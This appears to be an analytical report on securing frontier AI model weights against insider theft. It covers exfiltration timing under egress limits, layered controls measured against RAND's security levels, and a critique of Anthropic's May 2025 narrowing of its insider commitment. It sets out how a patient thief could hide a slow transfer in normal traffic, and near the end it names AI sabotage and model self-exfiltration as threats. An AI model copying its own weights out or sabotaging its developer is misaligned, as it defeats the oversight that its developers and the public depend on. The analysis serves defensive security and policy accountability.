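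A thief could move a terabyte in about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The company has to detect the transfer, decide that it is a theft and cut the connection within that time. At the faster speed, it would need an automatic alert and someone on duty, day or night, who could block the traffic without asking permission. The company could still stop the theft at the slower speed if nobody looked at the alert until after a long weekend.

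A thief may not need the whole file, so the deadline is earlier. According to RAND, a model can still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, and in models made of many specialized parts, a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a way to make theft more feasible. The table gives transfer times for a one-terabyte model at full size and at a tenth of that size.

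| Limit on outgoing data | Full size (1 terabyte) | Effective size (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the full size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month (RAND's example of a researcher's quota) | 83 years | 8 years |

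These times assume that the thief uses all the available bandwidth, which would probably set off an alert. A patient thief could use a tenth of it and hide among normal traffic. At 10 megabits per second, stealing the full model would then take 93 days, and the compressed one a little over nine. Alerts for sudden increases would miss this, so the company also has to add up what leaves over weeks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends this accounting, along with checks for data hidden inside innocent-looking output. It also calls for hardware that enforces a fixed limit, so that a theft would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed.

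The limit on output has to leave room for legitimate work. At about four characters per token, 10 megabits per second could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text per second, which might not be enough for a very popular model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought companies could do it without much harm to legitimate users and found it extremely useful. Others thought it was ineffective and would do severe harm.

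More recent proposals try to reduce the conflict. Text is much easier to compress than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing a model's answers and setting a stricter limit on outgoing data. In its most restrictive design, the strongest model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full response for the customer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests placing systems that need a lot of data inside the protected environment, so their traffic never needs to cross the boundary. It acknowledges that the whole approach fails if a model is not much larger than the output it needs to send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a rule that data may leave a server only in reply to an incoming request, so an insider would have to arrange for requests from outside.

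At SL3, RAND's network limits apply to only some of the ways of using the weights. At SL4, they apply to every connection and the hardware enforces them, for instance through low-capacity cables, so an administrator can't raise them by changing a setting. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. They also have to allow a company to copy its weights deliberately, for example to a new data center. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy.

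In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems, as preliminary, although *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites the company as using such limits to provide strong guarantees. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time". It did not publish the rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how long a transfer of the weights would take. To limit the flow, Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and this had already improved its ability to detect problems. It also said that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

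### How much the controls reduce the risk together

Giving fewer people access can lower the chance that any of them attempts a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 26 percent for 300 people and about 5 percent for 50.

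If the approval requirement stops nine attempts in ten, each person's chance of a successful theft falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one theft in the year is then about 3 percent with 300 people and 0.5 percent with 50. Together, the two controls reduce a 26 percent chance of an attempt to a 0.5 percent chance of a theft.

This result depends on assumptions that a real insider could break. Approval does not stop an attempt in which the approver is complicit. If one attempt in five is of this kind and approval stops nine in ten of the others, the chance of a successful theft rises to about 8 percent with 300 people and 1.4 percent with 50.

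Cutting the number of people with access may also raise the chance that each remaining person attempts a theft. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights might make just as many approaches but concentrate them on 50 people. Each person's chance of attempting a theft could then be six times as high, which would bring the chance of at least one attempt back to 26 percent. In that case, access minimization would still make those people easier to screen and protect, but it would not make an attempt less likely.

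People may also act for a shared reason, such as a bitter dispute over how the company uses its models. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody considers theft, and in the tenth each person has a 1-in-100 chance of attempting it. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000 per person per year. But with 300 people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 95 percent in the tenth year and zero in the others. After several years without an attempt, a company could easily conclude, wrongly, that its staff pose little risk.

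The controls can fail together too. Suppose monitoring stops nine in ten of the attempts that get past approval. If the two controls fail independently, the chance of a successful theft among 300 people falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. The chance stays at 3 percent if every flaw that defeats approval also defeats monitoring, which could happen if the same administrator can switch off both. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the security team should believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had failed. A company with 100 controls that all rely on one sign-in system might have only one layer by this definition.

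### How Anthropic's controls compare with RAND's

The table compares the controls that Anthropic described in May 2025 with the measures in RAND's 2024 study that apply most directly to insiders. Each of RAND's levels also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Control | Anthropic, May 2025 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | Minimum access for each role; no published number | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access | Reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection and counterintelligence support |
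| Use of the weights | Restricted storage and time-limited sessions | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Simple, specialized hardware for every outside connection | Isolated networks or tamperproof devices |
| Approval | A second person for each request | Two people for changes to sensitive code; security review of sensitive actions | At least 24 hours to review changes to the interface | Nobody works with the system alone |
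| Monitoring | Central logs, alerts and decoys | Automated detection, manual checks and an insider threat program | Logs protected by hardware; alerts for any unfamiliar activity | Frequent inspection of devices |
| Outgoing data | Preliminary limits | Limits on some interfaces | Hardware limits on all connections | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |

Of Anthropic's measures, the approval procedure most closely matches RAND's recommendations at SL3. The largest uncertainty is how many people have access and what they can do with it. Anthropic may have left stronger measures out of its public account to avoid informing attackers.

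RAND's tamperproof devices for SL5 would address collusion more directly than adding another approver would. The weights would exist only inside hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights, so even a group of authorized employees couldn't approve their release. RAND knew of no company that had built such a device, and many design questions remained, including how to move the weights from one device to another.

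### The cost to research

Asking a colleague for approval may take only a few minutes, but many of RAND's other measures would change how researchers work. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so they would not satisfy RAND's rules for SL3. Developers would have to rebuild them or use them in an isolated room. At SL4, widely used machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it depends on so much outside code. At SL5, a company would leave a broken service offline rather than connect an unapproved device to repair it.

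RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Thiergart argued in May 2025 that dividing information as strictly as secret US government programs do would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the data centers, and considered it an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at SL5.

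Anthropic was more optimistic in 2023, when it acknowledged that security sometimes interferes with productivity but said creative solutions could limit the effect. By 2025 it was using Claude to help review routine code changes so the additional checks would not slow its engineers too much. These are opinions and examples, and RAND, Thiergart and Anthropic give no measurement of how much a given set of controls slows research.

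Without such a measurement, it's hard to say how strict a company's rules should be. Stricter rules don't always make the weights safer, because employees who have to wait too long will ask for exceptions, permanent permissions and faster approvals. If managers agree, the company may have stricter rules on paper but the same gaps an insider could have used before.

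## What did Anthropic change in May 2025?

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic rewrote a footnote in its ASL-3 Security Standard and left the rest of the standard's text unchanged. The standard listed the groups that Anthropic had to keep from stealing its model weights, including "internal employees", and the footnote to that term set the limits of the commitment.

### The old footnote and the new one

In the old footnote, from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised robust controls "to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new footnote, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders. It also defined basic and sophisticated insiders, but not state-compromised ones.

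Anthropic made a smaller edit that it did not mention in the changelog. It had promised to strengthen its insider protections as part of its preparations for ASL-4, the next level up. After the edit, it promised to do so while preparing for "higher security levels".

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how much it had promised before, and the phrase "most insider risk" is vague. A company could remove most of the risk posed by its staff and still employ a few engineers who could steal the weights. On that reading, Anthropic had never promised to stop an engineer with direct access, and the new footnote only made this clear.

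The old standard listed employees as in scope and named one exception, so most readers would assume there were no others. In its changelog, Anthropic described only what the old text had "explicitly" excluded, which leaves room to argue that it had excluded others implicitly. But the company's earlier plans also suggest that it had not. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 safeguards. It planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", to give researchers tools that did not touch the weights directly, and to have testers simulate attacks by insiders. These plans would make little sense if the company had thought that staff with access were out of scope until ASL-4.

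Anthropic's wording also suggests that these insiders had been in scope until the May 2025 update removed them. Anthropic described several earlier amendments as clarifications, including the 2024 one that set out which attackers ASL-3 covered, but it wrote that the May 2025 update "excludes" these insiders.

### Who moved out of scope

The table applies that reading to five kinds of insider. The first three act for their own reasons and not for a government.

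| Insider | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nor can request access to systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope |
| Can request temporary access to those systems | In scope | Out of scope |
| Has persistent access to those systems | In scope | Out of scope |
| Works for a government, with ordinary skill | Unclear | Out of scope |
| Works for a government and is highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

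The entry marked "unclear" comes from a conflict within version 2.1, which version 2.2 removed. The main text of both versions excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do it. A government that bribes an Anthropic engineer has almost certainly targeted Anthropic, so the main text excluded that engineer regardless of her skill. But version 2.1's footnote implied that she was out of scope only if she was highly sophisticated.

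For insiders who work for governments, then, the amendment was mostly editorial. The substantive change concerns employees who can access the weights and might steal them for money, out of a grievance or on principle. Suppose an engineer who is allowed to request access copies the weights and sells them to a competitor. Under version 2.1, the theft would have been evidence that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard, whereas under version 2.2 it would have been irrelevant.

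The amendment kept all of the standard's controls but changed which attacker they had to withstand. Both versions called for minimizing and monitoring access to the weights, for audits, and for tests by expert "red-teamers", who attack a system with its owner's permission. If a red-teamer playing the part of an engineer with access had extracted the weights, Anthropic would have had to fix the problem before declaring the old standard met, but not before declaring the new one met.

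### What "sophisticated" means

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill. A researcher who joined last month and knows little about security would be a sophisticated insider if her job lets her request access to a system that processes the weights. An accountant without such access would be a basic insider, even if he once broke into corporate networks for a living.

The exclusion covers anyone who can request access, including an engineer who never asks or whose colleagues refuse every request. If a company minimizes access by replacing permanent access with temporary access that a colleague must approve, it makes theft harder, but everyone who can file a request stays outside the promise. The excluded group would shrink only if fewer people were eligible to ask.

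The two definitions also overlap. A basic insider is one who "does not have" persistent or temporary access, and a sophisticated insider is one who has persistent access or "can request" temporary access. An engineer who can request access but does not currently have it meets both definitions. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude her from the promise, because otherwise it would stop covering her whenever a colleague approved her request and cover her again when her access expired.

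"Access" has to mean authorized access. Otherwise, if the accountant found a flaw that let him read the weights, he would change from a basic insider to a sophisticated one when he succeeded, and no insider theft could break the promise. If access means authorized access, version 2.2 still makes a worthwhile commitment that employees who aren't authorized to access the weights are unlikely to find a way to do so.

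Other passages that Anthropic left unchanged make the promise look broader than that. "Internal employees" stayed on the list of attackers in scope. The policy's executive summary still described the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", which would include an engineer who steals weights to sell them. On the day of the launch, Anthropic also described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", using "sophisticated" in its ordinary sense. A reader could conclude from these statements that the standard covered a clever employee acting on her own behalf, and within the policy only the footnote and the changelog show otherwise.

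### From the amendment to the launch

Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 before the amendment. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if tests had not yet shown that the model needed them. On 31 March it issued version 2.1, whose changelog entry does not mention insiders. It issued version 2.2 on 14 May and launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May.

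Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, publicly criticized the amendment the next day. He objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, since nobody outside the company knew what share of its employees could access systems that process weights, or exactly what counted as such a system.

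Anthropic disclosed the change more openly in some places than in others. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing it) propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company. Anthropic must also publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences. Its policy page listed version 2.2 as "a minor revision", explained which insiders were now excluded, and linked a marked-up comparison with the previous version. In the changelog, Anthropic said it made the change because the dangers behind the standard did not depend much on these insiders. Greenblatt gave the company credit for the page and for explaining its changes.

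In the launch report's list of excluded attackers, Anthropic referred readers to version 2.2 for the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders but did not mention that it had excluded sophisticated insiders eight days earlier.

The edit labeled "minor" was short, but its effect was minor only if few employees could reach the weights or those who could posed little risk. Readers could not check either condition from the policy page.

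### What the policy required of a model in doubt

Greenblatt's more serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its policy before amending it. That depends on when the policy required ASL-3 security, and those rules were the same in both versions.

Anthropic tested each significantly more capable model against a set of capability thresholds. The important one for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

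Anthropic also said that if a model needed ASL-3 protection and the company could not provide it immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two executives would share their plan with the board and the Trust. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected to do this only rarely. Until ASL-3 security was in place, it would not train other models of comparable or greater capability, and it would pause any training run that reached that level.

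Under these rules, if Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security while version 2.1 was in force, and Anthropic's controls could not stop an engineer with access to the weights from stealing them, the company had to isolate or delete the weights and stop training comparable models. That would be a strong motive for narrowing the standard, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was in that position.

### Was the activation voluntary?

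Anthropic described activating ASL-3 as precautionary. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed it, was still evaluating the model, and might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if it found they were enough. The company pointed out that its policy allowed it to deploy a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

"Precautionary" describes Anthropic's doubt about what the model could do. Anthropic's policy allowed it to deploy a model only if it had shown that the model was far enough below the threshold or had put ASL-3 in place. Anthropic reported that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so the policy did not allow it to launch Opus 4 on 22 May under ASL-2. This requirement matters because if the activation had been purely voluntary, the standard would not yet have applied to Anthropic, and the company could not have violated it.

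The weeks before the launch are harder to judge. The duty to upgrade began when Anthropic determined that it couldn't make the required showing. Under the policy, a decision was "ideally" due within about a month after a model qualified for full testing, but this was not a firm deadline. Anthropic did not explain how it would store a model that was still being tested. The policy applied the same two conditions to storing a model as to deploying it, so one could argue that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security as soon as its weights existed, though that would leave no time for testing.

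Whether the old footnote ever applied to Opus 4 depends on when Anthropic made the determination. If it did so before 14 May, the old footnote applied for at least a short time. Otherwise, only the new one has applied.

### Did Anthropic meet the old standard?

Greenblatt suspected that the controls Anthropic had ready satisfied the new footnote but not the old standard. He asked why Anthropic would have changed the standard if those controls already met it.

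The inference has some force, because companies seldom rewrite a promise they are comfortably keeping. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to examine the footnote closely in the weeks before the launch. Version 2.1 required a Safeguards Report, and its drafters would have had to argue that the company was highly protected against its own employees, including engineers with access. They might have believed that the controls were decent but been unable to prove it. Under the policy, failing to make the case had the same consequences as a failure of the controls.

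The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A company preparing to declare that it had met a standard would naturally review which attackers the standard should cover. If it honestly concluded that insiders with access added little to the danger, it would want to amend the text before the declaration. An amendment eight days before the launch is about what one would expect whether or not that was the reason.

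A breach would have required three things. Anthropic would have to have determined before 14 May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, its controls would have to have fallen short of the old footnote, and it would have to have lacked interim measures that closed the gap. Greenblatt himself listed several ways in which at least one of these could be false:

- Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up. It could also have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.
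- A late security assessment may have revealed a gap, which the company then covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt thought that a company should not depend on last-minute assessments to stay in compliance.
- The company may have made its decision about Opus 4 only after the amendment. He hoped that this was wrong, since it would mean a decision at most eight days before the launch, and he thought it would be especially bad to hold back an evaluation until the bar was lower.

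The policy's rule for ambiguous wording allows another explanation. Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, and try to clarify it in the next update. If one of them had already decided that "most insider risk" left out engineers with access, the company complied by its own rules, and version 2.2 recorded that decision. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the changelog entry, which describes an exclusion and not a clarification. It would also mean that Anthropic had complied only under an interpretation of its commitment that it had not made public.

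### Evidence that could settle it

Three documents would do much to show what Anthropic changed: the decision on Opus 4's capabilities, with its date; the Safeguards Report on security; and any plan for interim measures that the executives shared with the board and the Trust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the report on its other ASL-3 standard, which concerns misuse by customers. For security, Anthropic's launch report has a summary that matches measures to the standard's criteria. According to the launch report, outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't include those suggestions, so readers can't tell whether the auditors discussed insider threats.

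Anthropic has admitted to breaking the letter of its policy before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, under a rule that required one every three months, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. At the same time it relaxed the rule it had just missed, extending the interval to six months. The May 2025 changelog entry contains no such admission. Given the earlier disclosure, that counts in the company's favour, but only slightly, because executives who read the old footnote narrowly would have seen nothing to admit.

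Employees were better placed than outsiders to notice if Anthropic violated its policy, and the policy gave them an anonymous channel for reporting violations. Greenblatt pointed out that the amendment made this check less useful. An engineer who understands security can judge Anthropic's by asking how she would steal the weights. If Opus 4 already required ASL-3 security on 13 May, an engineer with access who found an easy way to steal them had grounds to report that Anthropic was not meeting its standard. Two days later, under the amended policy, she could still have reported the weakness, but it would no longer have counted as a violation.

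Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, covering procedure and not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the board had properly approved version 2.2 without asking whether the controls in place in early May would have stopped an engineer from stealing model weights.

The public evidence makes a breach a reasonable suspicion but doesn't prove one, and Greenblatt did not claim to have proved it. He thought a brief lapse in the security of Opus 4 would have posed only a modest danger. He worried that outsiders had to take the company's word for it, and he expected the same problem to arise with more dangerous models.

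### Ratings and press coverage

The amendment attracted little attention at first. On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for dropping a different promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. The article gave 14 May as the date of the latest policy but did not mention the insider footnote.

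A spokesperson for Anthropic rejected the suggestion that the company could change its policy whenever it liked and cited the role of the board and the Trust. That answer also applies to the insider amendment, and it shows that a procedure existed. Anthropic has not made public whether the board or the Trust questioned the change.

The change reached a wider audience in July 2025, when SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, published ratings of AI companies' risk management. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored the companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0 percent meant a framework did not mention the matter, and 100 percent meant exemplary practice. Anthropic came first with 35 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, but Anthropic's score had fallen since the previous ratings in October 2024.

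TIME attributed the fall partly to the policy changes Anthropic made days before releasing its Claude 4 models. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The coverage confirms that the amendment counted against Anthropic, but it overstates the change. TIME described the company as having removed its commitments to tackle insider threats by the time it released models of that calibre, although the commitment on basic insiders remained. TIME also did not report how many points Anthropic lost for the insider change, and some of the differences between the two sets of scores arose because SaferAI had made its method more detailed since October. Campos's remark, like much of Greenblatt's criticism, was about how Anthropic made the change, so it could be right even if the weights became no easier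 to steal.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its own grades on the same day. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+, the best grade of any company. The reviewers credited Anthropic for its risk assessments, its alignment research and its decision not to train on users' data, among other things. The index is too broad to be a good guide to a single footnote, and Anthropic's overall grade doesn't answer the criticism of the amendment.

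*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) looked more closely at who oversees these policies. Of the twelve companies it covered, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, scoring 75 percent on that criterion against a median of zero. The study still concluded that current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, partly because so much of their language leaves room for discretion. Anthropic's policy gave much of that discretion to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposed changes to the standard, interpreted its ambiguous passages and decided whether the company had met it.

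## Do Anthropic's reasons for excluding these insiders hold?

Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion in its changelog, one for each capability threshold that then required ASL-3 security. If the reasons are sound, engineers who can access the weights add little danger at those capability levels, and Anthropic could reasonably leave them out of its promise whatever its motive. Otherwise, the amendment left a danger uncovered, even if Anthropic followed every rule in making it.

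### The two arguments

Anthropic's weapons argument concerns CBRN-3, the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards.
2. A universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely to give them that access than theft of the weights.
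3. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.
4. Those employees therefore don't significantly affect the risk, and the standard need not protect against them.

The AI R&D-4 threshold concerns models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The reasoning here, the sabotage argument, is shorter:

1. The danger is that AI systems working inside the company sabotage it on their own initiative.
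2. They can do this without anyone stealing their weights.
3. Protecting the weights from these employees therefore does little to reduce the danger.

If theft hardly matters, as both arguments suggest, a company has little reason to guard its weights against criminals either, but the ASL-3 Security Standard still required that. The third premise of the weapons argument distinguishes employees from criminals, because few people work on the weights while anyone with an internet connection can attack from outside. The sabotage argument has no such premise. Yet Anthropic required ASL-3 security for any model that reached AI R&D-4, and did not require the matching standard for misuse by customers. It must have thought that theft of such a model mattered somewhat, which is consistent with its statement that the threats "generally" do not depend on theft.

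### How one thief could reach many people

The weapons argument is that few people could steal the weights, so theft would have little effect on the number of users. This doesn't follow if a thief publishes the weights, because one engineer could then supply everyone. Anthropic conceded in another footnote of the same policy that its safeguards might be unable to pass their tests if the weights were released, since fine-tuning probably makes the safeguards easy to remove.

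Most thieves would have reasons not to publish a stolen model. Someone who steals for money wants the model to stay scarce, and a competitor wants to keep its advantage. But a thief acting on principle might publish it, for instance because they believe no company should own such a model, and a buyer could lose control of their copy. Greenblatt argued that as models become more valuable, people will want to steal them for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that a model stolen for profit could still end up spreading widely. He added that techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving, so a stolen copy could become more dangerous after the theft. Anthropic's tests already included a margin in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it enough to cross a threshold.

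Publication would not let everyone run the model, however. A model whose weights run to terabytes needs a server with several specialized chips, and someone has to write software for an architecture that Anthropic has not documented. A science graduate with a laptop could not do this. But if one capable person did, that person could remove the trained refusals, compress the weights and sell access to others over the internet, although the business would attract the attention of the police and Anthropic's lawyers.

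The expected number of people who get an unguarded model through a route in a given year is the chance that the route opens that year multiplied by the number of people it reaches. The figures below are invented for illustration. The 1 percent chance of theft lies between the two chances calculated earlier for people who need a colleague's approval, which were 0.5 percent for 50 people and 3 percent for 300.

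| Route to an unguarded model | Chance in a year | People reached | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak spreads before Anthropic fixes it | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| An insider steals the weights and sells them to one group | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| An insider publishes the weights, but few people can run them | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| An insider publishes the weights, and someone sells cheap access | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

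A jailbreak is twenty times as likely as a theft in every row, as Anthropic's second premise requires. Yet theft's contribution ranges from one ten-thousandth of the jailbreak's to five times as much. The two contributions are equal when a stolen model reaches 200,000 people. Which route contributes more therefore depends on how many people are assumed to use a stolen copy, and Anthropic did not discuss that number.

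The last row is an extreme case. If only one theft in ten ended that way and the rest stayed private, theft would give about 1,000 people access on average, half as many as the jailbreak. This count ignores how long people keep their access. The ASL-3 rules on misuse required Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, but nobody can recall published weights. If people could use the jailbreak for a month and the stolen model for a year, the jailbreak would provide 2,000 person-months of access and theft about 12,000. Time matters because Anthropic's detailed definition of CBRN-3 assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to work.

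The count also treats all users alike. Suppose one in 10,000 of the people who use the jailbreak wants to build a weapon. The 2,000 expected users then include 0.2 such people. The table's second row gives the same number if the buyer is a terrorist group whose 20 members all want to build one. Few thieves would sell to terrorists, so the true figure for that row should be far lower. Still, a theft that gives access to only a few people can be dangerous if those people want to build a weapon.

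Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the weapons argument than to the sabotage argument. He told a reader that there was a defensible case for the ASL-3 security bar at CBRN-3. He guessed that leaving the models of May 2025 completely unprotected would cause about 50,000 deaths a year on average, but he did not think they posed a high existential risk.

He also thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to be this dangerous, and that they had much weaker safeguards. If so, an attacker had easier options than stealing Claude, and a theft would have added less to the total danger. Greenblatt did not accept this as an excuse, because he understood the RSP as describing what would keep risk acceptable if every company followed a similar policy. Anthropic did not make this argument either. Its policy had a separate provision that allowed it to lower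 safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, but Anthropic did not invoke that provision in the changelog.

### A company's own reasons to be careful

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, later defended the exclusion on different grounds in a reply to Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about whether cloud providers' staff could steal the weights. Karnofsky argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against, and that promising to do so adds relatively little because a company has its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted. Given how capable models were at the time, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He said this could change with more capable models.

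The point about self-interest is plausible. A frontier model is among a developer's most valuable assets, and the company would lose a great deal if an engineer sold it. But a company also wants to keep out criminals and competitors, and Anthropic still made a promise about them. A company can choose its employees, check their backgrounds and limit what they do, which it can't do with strangers.

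Self-interest also has limits. A company will spend roughly as much on security as a theft would cost it, but most of the harm from a weapon built with a stolen model would fall on other people. Strict access rules also slow research, which is a constant disadvantage for a company racing its competitors. Google had strong commercial reasons to protect the designs of its AI chips, yet it took nineteen months to learn of Ding's first upload.

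In the same exchange, Karnofsky pointed out that people can have authorized access to weights and still be unable to take them out of the company. This supports the premise that few employees are capable of theft, but it makes the premise depend on Anthropic's controls. If approvals, monitoring and data limits stop most engineers with access from copying the weights, few are capable of theft because Anthropic is already protected against most insiders with access. The amended standard no longer required Anthropic to show that it had this protection. If the controls are weak, the number of employees capable of theft could be as large as the number with access, which Anthropic had not published.

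### Stolen weights and a rival's research

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because of the CBRN-3 capability threshold, so the sabotage argument mattered less for that model than for later ones under the same standard.

Greenblatt objected that Anthropic's reasoning overlooks what a thief could do with a model that automates research. Such a model works fast, costs little and exceeds human experts in some narrow skills, so a less careful company or a hostile government that obtained it could use it to develop further AI considerably faster. This would be dangerous even if no AI system sabotaged anything.

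Greenblatt's stronger point was about the range of models that ASL-3 had to cover. A security standard must be adequate for the most capable model it protects, and ASL-3 applied from AI R&D-4 until the next threshold, AI R&D-5. Anthropic defined AI R&D-5 as a dramatic acceleration, in which AI makes two years of ordinary progress in one. It measured progress in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods. It roughly estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold (35²). Greenblatt guessed that models at the bottom of the range would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. He thought Anthropic might not require stronger security until models made it about five times as fast, or even later if measurements lagged behind events.

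A rival that is a year behind and steals the weights catches up at once, even if the model doesn't speed up its research. If the model makes its research 1.5 times as fast, the rival completes 18 months of work in the following year. If the model makes it five times as fast, the rival completes five years of work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said the leading American companies were often only a few months apart.

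To speed up its research this much, a thief would need enough computing power to run many copies of the model, so the main beneficiaries would be large AI companies and governments. Even before the amendment, the ASL-3 standard did not cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. Part of Greenblatt's objection is therefore to the level of security that Anthropic required at AI R&D-4, and he suggested requiring ASL-4 there instead. Only a narrower part concerns the amendment, namely that an engineer acting for herself could sell the weights to another AI company. Such a theft is plausible, and the sabotage argument gives no reason to think it would be harmless.

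Anthropic's earlier reasoning supports him. When it added an AI research threshold in October 2024, it warned that such capabilities could produce rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate the risks. Stolen weights would create the same problem at a company that might be even less able to evaluate the risks, a concern the sabotage argument doesn't address.

It also separates sabotage from theft too sharply. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the ways a model could cause harm. Self-exfiltration means the model copies its own weights out of the company. An AI system with access to the servers is then in much the same position as a dishonest engineer, and a limit on outgoing data would restrain both. By August 2026, Anthropic was treating protection of the weights as part of its defence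 against sabotage. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, includes model weight security among the measures that can block harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### Criminals who use an employee's account

Even if both arguments were sound, excluding these insiders could undermine the rest of the claim. Criminals often get into a company by hijacking an employee's account to use that person's access. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime without meeting the original bar, at least if the exclusion covered a large share of its technical staff. If an excluded engineer can steal the weights with her ordinary access, a criminal, whom the claim does cover, may be able to do the same by taking over her computer.

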